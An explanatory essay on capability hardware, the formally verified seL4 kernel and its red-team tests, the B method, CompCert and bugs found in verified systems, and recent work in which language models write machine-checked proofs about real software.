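Capsicum limits what an attacker can do after taking over a program. CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, also prevents many takeovers. In languages such as C, a *pointer* is a plain memory address, and a program can do arithmetic on it that makes it point to something else. CHERI replaces pointers with capabilities that contain an address, lower and upper bounds, and a set of permissions.

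The processor also stores a hidden one-bit *tag* with each capability. If a program overwrites the capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag and will no longer accept those bits as a capability. This prevents forgery without the separate storage that KeyKOS used.

Suppose a program sets aside 16 bytes for a user's name, at addresses 4,096 to 4,111. The byte at 4,112 belongs to a different variable, which records whether the user is an administrator. An attacker enters a name of 17 characters, and the program copies it without checking the length.

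On an ordinary processor, the last character is written to address 4,112 and may give the attacker administrator rights. On a CHERI processor, the program writes through a capability that covers addresses from 4,096 up to but not including 4,112. The first 16 characters fit, but when the program tries to write the next one, the processor compares its address with the upper bound and raises an error before writing it. The attacker can't widen the bounds, because a program can only derive new capabilities with the same or narrower bounds from those it already has.

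The protection depends on where the compiler sets the bounds. If the name and the administrator flag are in one record and the bounds enclose the whole record, the write succeeds. Bounds also don't help if a program keeps a capability to memory it has released and that now holds something else. This is the revocation problem again, and software has to find and cancel the old capabilities before it reuses the memory.

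Microsoft's security researchers reviewed the memory-safety flaws reported to the company in 2019 and estimated that CHERI, together with other protections, would have stopped at least two thirds of them. CHERI's own developers adapted an open-source desktop system of about six million lines, changing roughly one line in 4,000, and estimated that CHERI would have stopped nearly three quarters of the past flaws they examined. Both estimates come from reading old bug reports, but attackers facing CHERI machines would concentrate on the remaining flaws, so successful attacks might fall by less than these shares suggest. Stopping a flaw also often means halting the program, so a medical device or an aircraft would still need a safe fallback.

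A CHERI capability takes twice the memory of a 64-bit pointer, so programs that use many pointers tend to slow down most. The chip company Arm built a CHERI processor, Morello, as a research prototype, so its speed is a poor guide to how much CHERI would slow a finished product. Commercial designs have come mainly from smaller companies, such as Codasip and SCI Semiconductor, and are for embedded devices. Research systems have gone further, and Esswood's *CheriOS* describes an operating system for CHERI-style hardware that treats every component as actively malicious, including the operating system itself, while still letting programmers write in C.

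### Misusing authority that a program needs

Much less evidence comes from large deployments than from designs and prototypes. One of the clearest recent cases is the seL4 kernel, which uses capabilities. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the kernel has run in mass-produced electric cars since 2024. Such deployments make it plausible that capabilities are practical in products, but they don't show how many attacks the capabilities stopped.

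The strongest argument for capabilities is that they limit what an attacker can reach through a compromised component. If a decompression program holds capabilities to only two files, an attacker who takes it over can reach only those two files, provided that the kernel and the hardware work correctly. This is true whichever bug in the program the attacker exploits.

Restricting which files a program can reach doesn't control what an attacker does with those files. A mail program needs to read its user's messages and send new ones. An attacker who takes it over can mail her private correspondence to himself using only capabilities she meant the program to have. Splitting the program into components helps with tasks such as searching old mail, which don't require the capability to send. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to code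 written by AI agents, using a compiler that rejects the code if a computation on secret data could send the data elsewhere. But the component that sends mail still needs both the text and the connection, so somebody has to specify which messages it may send.

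## The seL4 kernel and the helicopter test

The proofs for the A1 systems and EROS covered only their designs. Researchers in Sydney extended proof to the code of seL4, a small capability-based kernel written in C. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. Its users write "sorry" to mark a theorem they haven't yet proved. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the researchers completed the proof on 29 July 2009, when they removed the last "sorry".

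seL4 is a *microkernel*, which means that it contains only the functions that cannot run outside a kernel. It switches between programs, passes messages and controls which memory each program can reach. File systems, network software and device drivers all run as ordinary programs.

Even the memory for the kernel's own records comes from the programs it serves. To start a new *thread*, a stream of instructions that the kernel schedules separately, a program must first hand over some of its own memory to hold the kernel's record of that thread. Heiser, one of seL4's designers, explains that the kernel therefore cannot run out of memory, and that no program can starve another by making the kernel use up memory on its behalf.

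### Matching the code to the specification

The proof starts from an *abstract specification*, which defines what each kernel call does but not how. An executable model adds the data structures and algorithms. The C code implements the model, and a compiler turns the code into a binary, the machine instructions the processor runs. Each description after the first must *refine* the one before it, meaning that it allows only behavior that the earlier one allows.

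To prove that a concrete description refines an abstract one, the engineers first define a *state relation*, R, which holds between an abstract state a and a concrete state c when both describe the same situation. They then check two conditions.

- **The start.** Every initial state of the concrete kernel is related by R to an initial state of the abstract one.
- **The step.** If R(a, c) holds and the concrete kernel can move from c to c′, then the abstract kernel can move from a to some state a′ for which R(a′, c′) holds.

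Together, these conditions guarantee that every run of the concrete kernel matches a run the specification allows, by the same kind of induction that shows an invariant holds in every reachable state.

The scheduler, which chooses the next thread to run, is a good example. Suppose seL4 runs on an infusion pump with three threads. The dose gate (priority 200) and the display (priority 100) are ready to run, and the logger is waiting for data. Slightly simplified, the three descriptions cover this case as follows.

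| Description | State | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | A set of ready threads, containing the gate and the display | Choose any thread in the set |
| Executable model | A list of ready threads for each priority, with the gate at 200 and the display at 100 | Choose the first thread on the highest-priority list that is not empty |
| C code | A record in memory for each thread, holding the address of the next record on its list | Find the first record for priority 200 and switch to that thread |

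The state relation between the specification and the model requires a thread to be in the set exactly when it is on one of the lists. The relation between the model and the C code requires that following the addresses in memory gives the same lists in the same order.

When the scheduler runs, the C code finds the gate's record and switches to the gate. The model takes the same step because the gate is first on the highest list, and the specification allows it because the gate is in the set. The gate is now running in all three descriptions, so the relations still hold. The specification would also have allowed the display to run, but the C code never runs it in this situation. Refinement permits this because it only requires that the specification allow whatever the code does.

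Suppose the C code has a bug, so that when a program deletes the display thread, the kernel frees its record but leaves the address on the list for priority 100. The pump keeps working as long as the gate is ready, so a test could easily miss the bug. The proof fails at the deletion, because the list in memory still contains a thread that is no longer in the set. To complete the proof, the engineers have to fix the code and establish the invariant that every address on a list belongs to an existing thread. Every other kernel call then has to preserve that invariant.

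The last stage, from C to binary, is automatic. seL4's developers compile the kernel with GCC, an ordinary compiler with hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and separate tools then check that the binary behaves as the proof assumes the C code does. On processors where this check is available, the compiler is no longer part of the trusted computing base. This is a worthwhile precaution because the developers recently had to deal with a version of GCC that miscompiled the call a thread uses to give up its turn.

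### Security properties on top

A kernel, like the pump gate with the missing rule, can match its specification and still allow harm. The team therefore proved security properties of the specification. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists three of them. A program cannot change data without authorization (*integrity*), interfere with other programs' access to resources (*availability*), or obtain information without authorization (*confidentiality*). These properties also hold for the code because it refines the specification.

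For integrity, the designer first decides which components may write to which others. On the pump, the display might be allowed to send messages to the gate but not to change the gate's memory. The theorem guarantees that no sequence of kernel calls by the display can change that memory, provided the initial distribution of capabilities follows the design. If the designer accidentally gives the display a capability to write to the gate's memory, the guarantee no longer applies. In some configurations, a verified program sets up the capabilities from a written description when the machine starts, which removes one opportunity for this mistake.

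Confidentiality was harder because it is a property of the whole set of a system's possible runs, and refinement does not preserve such properties in general. A specification that lets the scheduler choose any ready thread also allows a scheduler that chooses the gate when a secret bit is 0 and the display when it is 1. The display could then read the bit from when it runs. To rule this out, the specification has to fix the choices that could reveal a secret.

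seL4 does so by dividing programs into *domains* that run on a fixed timetable. For example, a Secret domain and an unclassified one might take turns of 10 milliseconds each. If the Secret domain has nothing to do, the processor stays idle for the rest of its turn, because giving the time to the other domain would reveal that the Secret domain was idle. This wastes processing time, and the confidentiality theorem applies only between domains, so threads within one domain get no such guarantee.

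Until recently, developers also had to compile one timetable into the kernel for the whole life of the system. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, reports that it has implemented and verified a more flexible scheduler. For instance, a system can now use long turns while its virtual machines start up and shorter ones afterwards. In August 2026 the company completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors.

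### Cost and assumptions

According to Heiser, the proof of functional correctness, from the specification down to the C code, took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools. It had 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 per line of code. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines as the developers have extended them to more properties and processors. Heiser argues that this was no more effort than developing high-assurance software in the traditional way, but that only a component as reusable as a kernel can justify it.

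Verification effort also grows with the square of the specification's size, according to research Heiser cites, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work. One likely reason is that each operation must preserve the invariants that all the others rely on. Splitting a specification of size n into k independent modules would in theory reduce the effort from n² to k × (n/k)², which is n²/k. But seL4 is hard to split this way because its functions depend heavily on one another. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, so hiring more people to repeat what the seL4 team did would not be enough to verify one.

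The guarantee also depends on things outside the proof. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets them out in unusual detail:

- **Hand-written machine code.** About 340 lines of assembly on Arm handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to the hardware. The proof takes them to be correct.
- **Starting up.** About 1,200 lines of boot code bring the kernel into its initial state, and the proof begins after they have finished.
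- **The processor.** The hardware must work as its formal model predicts. An attacker who can flip bits by accessing nearby memory cells over and over, a trick called Rowhammer, violates this assumption.
- **Caches.** Processors keep copies of recently used memory in a faster store, the cache. The proof assumes that the kernel's instructions for managing these copies do not affect its own behaviour.
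- **Devices that write to memory.** A network card can place incoming data straight into memory, and a faulty or malicious driver could make it overwrite the kernel. The designer has to verify such drivers or restrict the device with separate hardware.
- **Timing.** The confidentiality proof covers secrets that leak through stored data in the kernel, but it doesn't cover leaks through how long an operation takes.

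The proofs also cover only a kernel that runs on a single processor core. Proofcraft is extending them to systems where each core runs its own copy of seL4. This avoids the many additional orders of events that would be possible if several cores ran inside one kernel at the same time.

The list of assumptions is much shorter than the kernel, so people can inspect each one. Some, such as the absence of timing leaks, are known to be false on real processors, so a buyer whose secrets are at risk needs to protect against those leaks another way.

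### Attacking a helicopter in flight

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested how well this kind of assurance protects against skilled attackers. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. In 2013 a *red team*, a group of professional attackers working for DARPA, broke into the unmodified helicopter's systems and gained enough control to crash it or send it wherever they chose. Boeing had designed the helicopter for safety but not for security against intruders.

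The engineers concentrated on the mission computer, which communicates with the ground and passes instructions to the flight-control computer, rather than trying to verify all of the helicopter's software. The mission computer's software had run on Linux. They first put the existing system into a virtual machine on top of seL4, then split it into several parts. They gave the camera software, which was not critical to the flight, its own virtual machine and copy of Linux. They rebuilt some critical functions as small components that ran directly on seL4, and gave each component capabilities only for the communication it needed.

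In 2015 the red team had six weeks to attack the redesigned system. DARPA gave them full administrator rights inside the camera's virtual machine, so they did not have to break in from outside. They could do anything inside the virtual machine, including crash it, but they could not get out of it or disrupt the flight systems.

In February 2017 the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board while its mission computer was under attack. According to the seL4 team's 2018 account, the attacks came through malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter completed its flight safely and the pilot never had to touch the controls.

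The test with administrator rights is the more informative of the two. Its premise was that the attackers had already found an exploitable bug in Linux, so it tested only whether they could go any further. seL4's integrity proof is meant to rule that out, and experts failed to do it in six weeks. The flight provides less evidence because it demonstrated attacks that the engineers had prepared for.

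Neither test shows how much of the improvement came from the proof. HACMS also funded programming languages that prevent memory errors and tools that check a system's architecture, and the redesign removed unnecessary connections. The same architecture on an unverified microkernel might also have withstood the six weeks of attacks. Heiser notes that other commercial microkernels have had critical vulnerabilities, which makes the proof valuable, but the red team did not test a version built on one of them.

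DARPA later invited attendees of the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference to attack a drone protected by seL4, under the slogan "steal this drone". Heiser reports that nobody compromised the system. This is weaker evidence than the 2015 test, because conference visitors have less time and less reason to persist than a paid red team.

All of these trials were about keeping intruders away from the flight software. seL4 would not have helped if that software had made a bad decision, or if someone had given it a false position by imitating satellite signals.

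### Defects inside and outside the proofs

The bugs found since 2009 provide a longer record. The seL4 Foundation states that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since the correctness proof was finished, or an integrity defect since the integrity proofs were finished. It also acknowledges small defects in every unverified part, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers.

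The release notes provide a test of this claim. The table sorts the security defects from the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release*, *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) and *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) by how they relate to the proofs.

| Fixed in version | What could happen | Where it could happen | Relation to the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | A program crashes the kernel by having it send an interrupt to an unattached virtual processor | Arm with virtual machines and several cores | Outside: unverified configuration |
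| 14 | A program crashes the kernel because it keeps incorrect records of virtual processors | Intel-type processors with virtual machines | Outside: unverified configuration |
| 16 | A malicious virtual machine and its manager together run their own code inside the kernel | 64-bit Intel-type processors with virtual machines | Outside: unverified configuration |
| 16 | A program crashes the kernel by requesting a cache operation on memory that is no longer mapped | Some 32-bit Arm systems, including verified ones | Outside: assumption about caches |
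| 16 | A thread overwrites a register value that belongs to another thread | Arm with virtual machines, including verified configurations | Outside: assumption about switching threads |

None of the five contradicts the foundation's claim, but the two that affected verified configurations show how narrow it is. A program could cause the cache crash by mapping a piece of memory, removing the table the mapping depended on, and then having the kernel clean the cache for that memory. The kernel did not check whether the memory was still mapped, so the hardware raised an error while the kernel was running and the whole system stopped.

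The proof did not catch the missing check because its model of the hardware treated cache operations as harmless, and in that model the kernel met its specification. On a real processor, a program with enough authority could crash the verified kernel, including every earlier version. The foundation rated the defect critical. Systems built with the two standard frameworks were safe in practice because those frameworks do not give components the necessary capabilities.

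An earlier bug had a similar cause. The kernel was more permissive than the hardware, so a program could halt the kernel by requesting a cache operation on memory it was only allowed to read. In March 2026, four months before the release of version 16, Heiser wrote that the verification ruled out kernel crashes. His article names correct hardware behaviour as an assumption, but a reader who took the statement about crashes by itself would have been wrong about some verified 32-bit systems.

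Version 16 also provides evidence that proof finds bugs that testing misses. In June 2026 Proofcraft finished verifying seL4's *mixed-criticality* version on RISC-V, an open processor design. This version lets a designer limit how much processor time each task can use. For example, a network driver might get 2 microseconds in every 10, so that it can respond quickly without delaying a control task that must finish on time. According to the release notes, work on this proof and on the unfinished equivalent for 64-bit Arm exposed several of the problems that version 16 fixes, even though the developers already ran hundreds of tests on every change to the kernel. The code had no completed proof when the bugs were found, so they too count as defects outside the verified code.

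Version 17, released later in 2026, followed an audit of code that the proofs do not cover. The developers fixed problems in unverified configurations and examined the parts of verified configurations that fall outside the theorems. The foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting several of the issues, and recommended that users upgrade because the release included security fixes.

On this evidence the claim holds, although the foundation is judging its own product and its rule for counting is strict. When a false assumption leads to a failure, the foundation attributes the failure to the assumption, even if the fix is a new check in the kernel. Users care whether the machine crashes, so a better measure for them is the number of failures in verified configurations, which is small but not zero. There is also a good case for publishing the assumptions. Both of the version 16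 defects that affected verified systems were in areas the developers had already identified as unproved, so auditors knew where to look.

### Why few products use it

The Chinese manufacturer NIO makes the electric cars that use seL4. Heiser reports that the kernel also protects national security systems and is part of SureVoice, a system for communication between aircraft and the ground. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has built an operating system for satellites on it. These uses are serious but few for a free kernel whose source code and proofs have been public since 2014.

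Heiser thinks the main obstacle has been the difficulty of building anything on top of seL4. It has no file system, network software or device drivers, and he calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Designing a fast and flexible system from such basic parts takes expertise that few people have. Most of the successful products came from teams that worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates of UNSW Sydney, the creators' university.

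Ready-made operating systems for seL4 are starting to reduce this problem. LionsOS divides its functions into components that mostly have fewer than 500 lines of code. A second-year student wrote its driver for one Ethernet controller in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. Developers can also run an unmodified Linux driver inside a virtual machine, as long as nothing critical depends on it. The seL4 Foundation also reports an experimental version of Sculpt, an operating system for general-purpose computers, that runs on seL4.

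Small components also reduce the effort of proof. Because seL4 isolates them, engineers can verify each one separately, which avoids much of the quadratic growth in effort that made the kernel so laborious to verify. Heiser expects the verification of LionsOS to be complete in 2027, using automatic tools for work that people did by hand for the kernel. Language models may reduce the effort further, as Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues.

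A harder problem is that customers often want features the proofs do not yet cover. Many buyers want support for several processor cores, cloud companies want virtual machines on Intel-type processors, and carmakers want the mixed-criticality version, whose proof on 64-bit Arm is unfinished. The bug that version 14 fixed had been in the Intel virtual-machine code since version 4. The person who found and fixed it works for Neutrality, which is building a cloud-hosting platform on seL4 and extending the proofs to support it. Until such work is finished, a product can run seL4 in an unverified configuration, so a buyer needs to find out which configuration it uses and which theorems apply.

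## Proved programs in use: a metro line, a C compiler and 123 libraries

Few programs besides a kernel justify the years of work that went into seL4's proofs. The software of a driverless metro does because a fault in it can kill passengers, and a compiler does because a bug in it can introduce errors into every program it compiles. In 2026 language models also began to write proofs about ordinary open-source libraries, which experts would rarely have had time to verify by hand.

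### Deriving a metro's software from its specification

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. Matra Transport developed the safety-critical software with the *B method*, devised by the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial. Engineers using B first write an abstract specification in the language of set theory. They then refine it in steps, replacing sets with arrays and choices left open with specific ones, until a tool can translate the result into an ordinary programming language, which for Line 14 was Ada.

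As with seL4, each description may specify only behavior that the previous one allows. At each step a tool generates *proof obligations*, statements the engineers must prove to show that the step is sound.

In a much simplified example, a track has N numbered blocks and a train in block t is moving towards higher numbers. The software has to choose a limit m, the last block the train may enter. The specification allows any m from t to N, provided that no block from t + 1 to m is occupied, but does not describe how to find one. The implementation starts with m = t and adds 1 while m is less than N and block m + 1 is free. The engineers supply an invariant for this loop, "blocks t + 1 to m are free and m ≤ N", and have to prove roughly the following.

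1. The invariant holds at the start. When m = t there are no blocks from t + 1 to m, so none of them is occupied.
2. Each turn of the loop preserves it. If blocks t + 1 to m are free and block m + 1 is free too, then blocks t + 1 to m + 1 are free.
3. The loop ends, because N − m falls by 1 each time and cannot go below 0.
4. The value that the software returns satisfies the specification.

With our train in block 4 and another in block 9, m rises to 8 and stops there. If the programmer returns m + 1 by mistake, the fourth obligation requires block m + 1 to be free, but the loop may have stopped because that block is occupied. The engineers can't prove the obligation, and they can trace it to the faulty line before any train has run.

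A program that always returns t also meets the specification, even though no train would ever move. The engineers need a separate requirement to rule this out, as with the pump that never starts its motor.

The metro line's software had about 110,000 lines of B, which became about 87,000 lines of Ada, and about 29,000 proof obligations. Automatic provers handled most of these. Abrial later estimated that about 8 percent needed human guidance, which took roughly seven person-months. That is little work for software of this size, but it excludes the larger job of writing the specification and its refinements.

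Behm and other engineers on the project reported in *Météor* (1999) that nobody had found a bug in the proved software after the proof was finished, either in testing or in the first months of service. More than ten years later the software was still at version 1.0. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes an official of RATP, the line's operator, who said in 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time".

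CLEARSY sells the tool that supports the B method, and Behm and colleagues were judging their own work. Still, a serious failure on a busy public metro would be hard to hide, so the record is good evidence that the method worked there. But a metro is a favourable case, because the operator controls the track and everything that runs on it, the rules change slowly, and a train can usually respond to trouble by stopping.

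### What a verified compiler preserves

A proof about source code may not hold for the compiled program if the compiler translates the code wrongly. Line 14's designers dealt with this at run time. The computers store a check code with each value. If a fault in the compiler or the hardware corrupts a calculation, the check code no longer matches and the system goes to a safe state.

CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed in France, deals with it by proof. Its main theorem concerns *observable behaviour*: the sequence of a program's inputs and outputs, and whether it finishes or runs for ever. Let S be a source program and T its translation. If CompCert produces T, and S never does anything whose effect the C language leaves undefined, then

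behaviours(T) ⊆ behaviours(S).

A compiler *preserves semantics* if it meets this condition. The two sets of behaviours need not be equal, because C leaves some choices to the compiler. For example, if an expression calls one function that prints A and another that prints B, C allows either order. The source program then has two possible behaviours, "AB" and "BA", and a translation that always prints "AB" is correct.

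If S writes past the end of an array, its behaviour is undefined and the theorem guarantees nothing about T. The theorem applies only when CompCert produces a result, so CompCert may still reject a program or crash while compiling it. T also reproduces any mistakes in S's defined behaviour, such as giving a patient ten times the right dose.

CompCert translates a program through a series of intermediate languages. Each stage has its own proof, built on a relation between states like the one for seL4, and the proofs combine because a refinement of a refinement is still a refinement. For some stages, checking the output is easier than proving the algorithm correct. The algorithm that chooses which values to keep in the processor's registers is complicated, so the developers left it unproved and verified a small checker that stops the compilation if the algorithm's answer is wrong. The checker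 is a gate inside the compiler, used for the same reason as the pump's gate.

### Random programs against compilers

The best independent test of CompCert came from a search for bugs in C compilers generally. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs with no undefined behaviour. Each program prints a checksum of its variables when it finishes. The researchers compiled the same program with several compilers and ran the results. If the checksums differed, at least one compiler had produced wrong code.

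Three years of testing C compilers uncovered more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

That includes CompCert, but its wrong-code bugs were in a part of the front end that had no proof at the time. The paper, as quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), calls it striking that CompCert had none of the "middle-end" bugs found in all the other compilers. The middle end, which rearranges and optimizes a program, was verified in CompCert. After the developers fixed the front end, Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time to look for more wrong code and found none.

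They did find a flaw in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The PowerPC instruction that reserves memory for a function's variables has only 16 bits for the amount, so a single step can reserve at most about 32,000 bytes. The model left out this limit. The proof was valid for the modeled processor, but for functions with very large amounts of data, CompCert issued instructions that the real processor could not represent. In this case the assembler, the unverified program that handles CompCert's output, rejected the instructions, so they never became wrong code.

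The comparison with other compilers is not quite even, because CompCert performs fewer optimizations than GCC or LLVM and so has fewer places for bugs to occur. But the number of optimizations alone does not easily explain why the bugs found in CompCert were all in its unproved part, when the same people wrote both parts.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues looked more systematically for the remaining bugs. They reviewed and tested the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers, and found 16 bugs. Some of these crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients.

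| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface between proved and unproved code | 11 | A server that crashes while saving a snapshot of its data can lose the data |
| Specification | 3 | A specification meant to guarantee that each request runs exactly once did not do so |
| Verification tools | 2 | Interrupting the prover could make an incorrect program pass as verified |

They found no mistakes in the distributed protocols, which are notoriously easy to get wrong but were covered by the proofs. Most of the bugs were in thin layers of code connecting the proved part to the disk and the network. For example, a proof might assume that saving a file either succeeds completely or has no effect, but a computer can lose power halfway through.

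Such assumptions can be tested. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit focused on the interfaces that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The systems they studied were research prototypes, so the number of bugs is a poor guide to how many a finished product would contain. The location of the bugs is more informative, because it matches the pattern in CompCert and seL4.

### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

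In October 2026 Anthropic published the results of a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which the language model Claude wrote the proofs. The project used libraries in OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for *fuzzing* open-source software (running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to find any that make it crash).

To fuzz a library, a developer writes a short function, the entry point, that accepts any string of bytes and passes it to the library. This function already contains most of a specification, because the developer believes that no string of bytes should crash the library. A fuzzer checks this claim for some strings, and turning the test into a theorem means proving it for all of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives enough detail to reconstruct the main steps.

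1. The entry point and the library become a single compiled program for RISC-V processors.
2. A formal statement sets out the expected outcome: for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.
3. Claude writes a proof of that statement for Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq.
4. Rocq's kernel, the small program that has to be trusted, checks each step and accepts or rejects the proof.

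The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. The proof therefore has to cover them by reasoning about the program's instructions, as the two checks on the pump's counter covered every value of its register.

A proof can expose a bug that testing may miss. For example, a library might read a length from the first four bytes of a file and set aside that many bytes of memory plus one. If the length is 4,294,967,295, the largest number four bytes can hold, adding 1 in a 32-bit register gives 0, so the library sets aside no memory and then writes past the end of it. A fuzzer that picks lengths at random has about one chance in 4.3 billion of hitting the bug on each attempt, although good fuzzers improve the odds by trying extreme values. A prover has to show that there is enough memory for every length, so the proof cannot succeed until the bug is fixed.

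### What the project achieved

Claude proved the property for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. EconoTimes reports that the work took a few weeks. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, says the proofs total about 180 million lines. It gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, which is about 33 lines of proof per machine instruction. seL4's original correctness proof had fewer than 25 lines per line of C, and a line of C usually becomes several instructions, so Claude's proofs are much longer for the amount of code they cover. Their length matters less than it would if a person had written them, because nobody has to read them.

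OpenNET reports that the attempt to prove the libraries safe also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and that Claude prepared fixes. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. The total includes logical errors as well as memory errors, so it's unclear how many of the bugs an attacker could have used. But because developers had already fuzzed these libraries, the result is fairly strong evidence that proof finds bugs that fuzzing misses.

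The guarantee covers only the chosen entry points, and an application may call the same library through other functions or in a different order. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof applies only to the corrected code and doesn't protect users of the old version. Claude also failed to prove some targets, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications so that others can try.

The model of the computer is also limited to a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, a RISC-V processor and a simplified Linux. Most servers and laptops use Intel-type or Arm processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions. A repaired source file helps users of any processor, but the theorem about the RISC-V program does not apply to versions compiled for other processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a machine-checked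 proof for a complete Linux program on a 64-bit Intel-type processor. Leip notes that this instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V, so the 239 proofs could not all be moved to it just by changing a setting.

The theorem's most important limit is that it only rules out crashes and similar errors. A library for reading XML could return an empty document for every file and still satisfy it. Proving that a program does its job requires a definition of that job, and few libraries have one as precise as the published standard for zlib, a widely used compression format. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to that standard.

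### Automating the proofs of seL4

A February 2026 study gives a more controlled measure of how well models write proofs, because people had already proved every theorem in the test. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 200,000 steps from seL4's proofs, each with an explanation of its purpose. They then tested it on 660 seL4 theorems whose proofs they had kept out of the training data, and it proved 341 of them (51.67 percent).

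The best earlier result was 27.06 percent, with GPT-4, but on a different selection of 340 theorems, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The new model is also far smaller, with 7 billion parameters, and a company can run it on its own computers without sending confidential code to anyone. It did about as well on 451 theorems from three other security projects, which suggests that its ability is not limited to seL4.

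This result does not show that the model could have done half the work on seL4, because the model was given each theorem along with the relevant definitions and the smaller results that the human proof relied on. Much of the original effort went into finding those smaller results and the invariants behind them, and into changing the specification when a proof failed. However, the model had to write each proof in one go, without seeing Isabelle's response to partial attempts. Larger models that can try again after an error should do considerably better, and by the autumn of 2026 such systems were completing whole proofs about compiled programs.

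One of them is AlphaProof Code, from Google DeepMind. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used it to verify the library behind the Signal messaging app. Its agents used Lean, another proof assistant, to write roughly 6.5 million lines of proof about the unmodified library's machine code. The theorems go well beyond the absence of crashes and establish, for example, *forward secrecy*, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot decrypt her earlier messages.

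### What becomes scarce

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that proof suits language models well because a proof checker rejects invalid steps, and the model must then try again. A model that invents false facts is a poor source for most purposes, but its proofs can be relied on if they pass a sound checker.

However, the checker only checks a proof against a statement, not whether the statement is the one people wanted. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. Their company sells verification services, so it benefits if customers believe this, but the way the large projects chose their tasks supports the argument.

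The 123 libraries came with fuzz tests that their developers had already written. An earlier project, Theorem's *lf-lean*, translated 1,276 statements from a Rocq textbook into Lean and checked that each translation was correct. Theorem estimates that this would have taken people about 2.75 years of work. A program was able to generate all the specifications because "correct" always meant that the translation matched the original. When a task has no original to match and no test to generalize, somebody has to decide what counts as correct.

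The Signal project had to do this for security properties, and a human guided the agent that wrote the specifications. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on the specifications and a model of the Arm processor, and the checker cannot confirm that either is correct. Together they are about 26,000 lines, roughly three times the length of seL4's C code. People have to read those lines carefully, because a mistake in them could make every proof that depends on them worthless. The processor model, at least, should be reusable, which would spread the work of checking it over many projects.

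Models of existing software raise the same difficulty. Python has no precise written definition, so a proof about a Python program needs a model of what CPython, the standard program for running Python code, does. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate its functions into Lean line by line. The translations reproduce details such as C's unsigned arithmetic, which wraps round to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. Using ordinary whole numbers would make the proofs easier, but the model would miss bugs that depend on the wrapping.

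Before trying to prove anything about a copy, the agents compared it with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. An agent that had not written the copy then reviewed it. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, covering about 16 percent of CPython. The work had also led to 418 bug reports. Andrews and Zhang consider most of the bugs small, but about 55 can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

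This is a sensible way to check a model, but even after agreement on tens of thousands of inputs, the model may still be wrong about a case that nobody tried. The proofs cover the model's behavior on every input, but they don't show that the real program always behaves the same way.

The software underneath a proved program also needs testing. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified version of zlib revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program relies on. Keles (2026) complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified". A buyer can learn more by asking for the theorem, the model of the machine it assumes, and the tests that compared that model with the real machine than from that label.

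## Android's move to memory-safe languages

Each of Claude's 239 no-crash proofs covers one compiled program. A type system guarantees less, but about far more code, because a rule enforced by a compiler holds in every program it accepts, and programmers don't have to write any proofs. Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, calls the rules suited to compiler enforcement *universal properties* because every program should obey them, whatever its purpose. One of them is *memory safety*, which means that a program uses only memory it is allowed to access, and only while that memory is valid. Google has been moving Android, its phone operating system, to memory-safe languages since about 2019, and has published unusually detailed figures on the results.

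### What the compiler rejects

A type system is *sound* if every program it accepts has the property the system guarantees. No compiler can work out exactly which programs will violate that property, so a sound type system has to reject some harmless programs.

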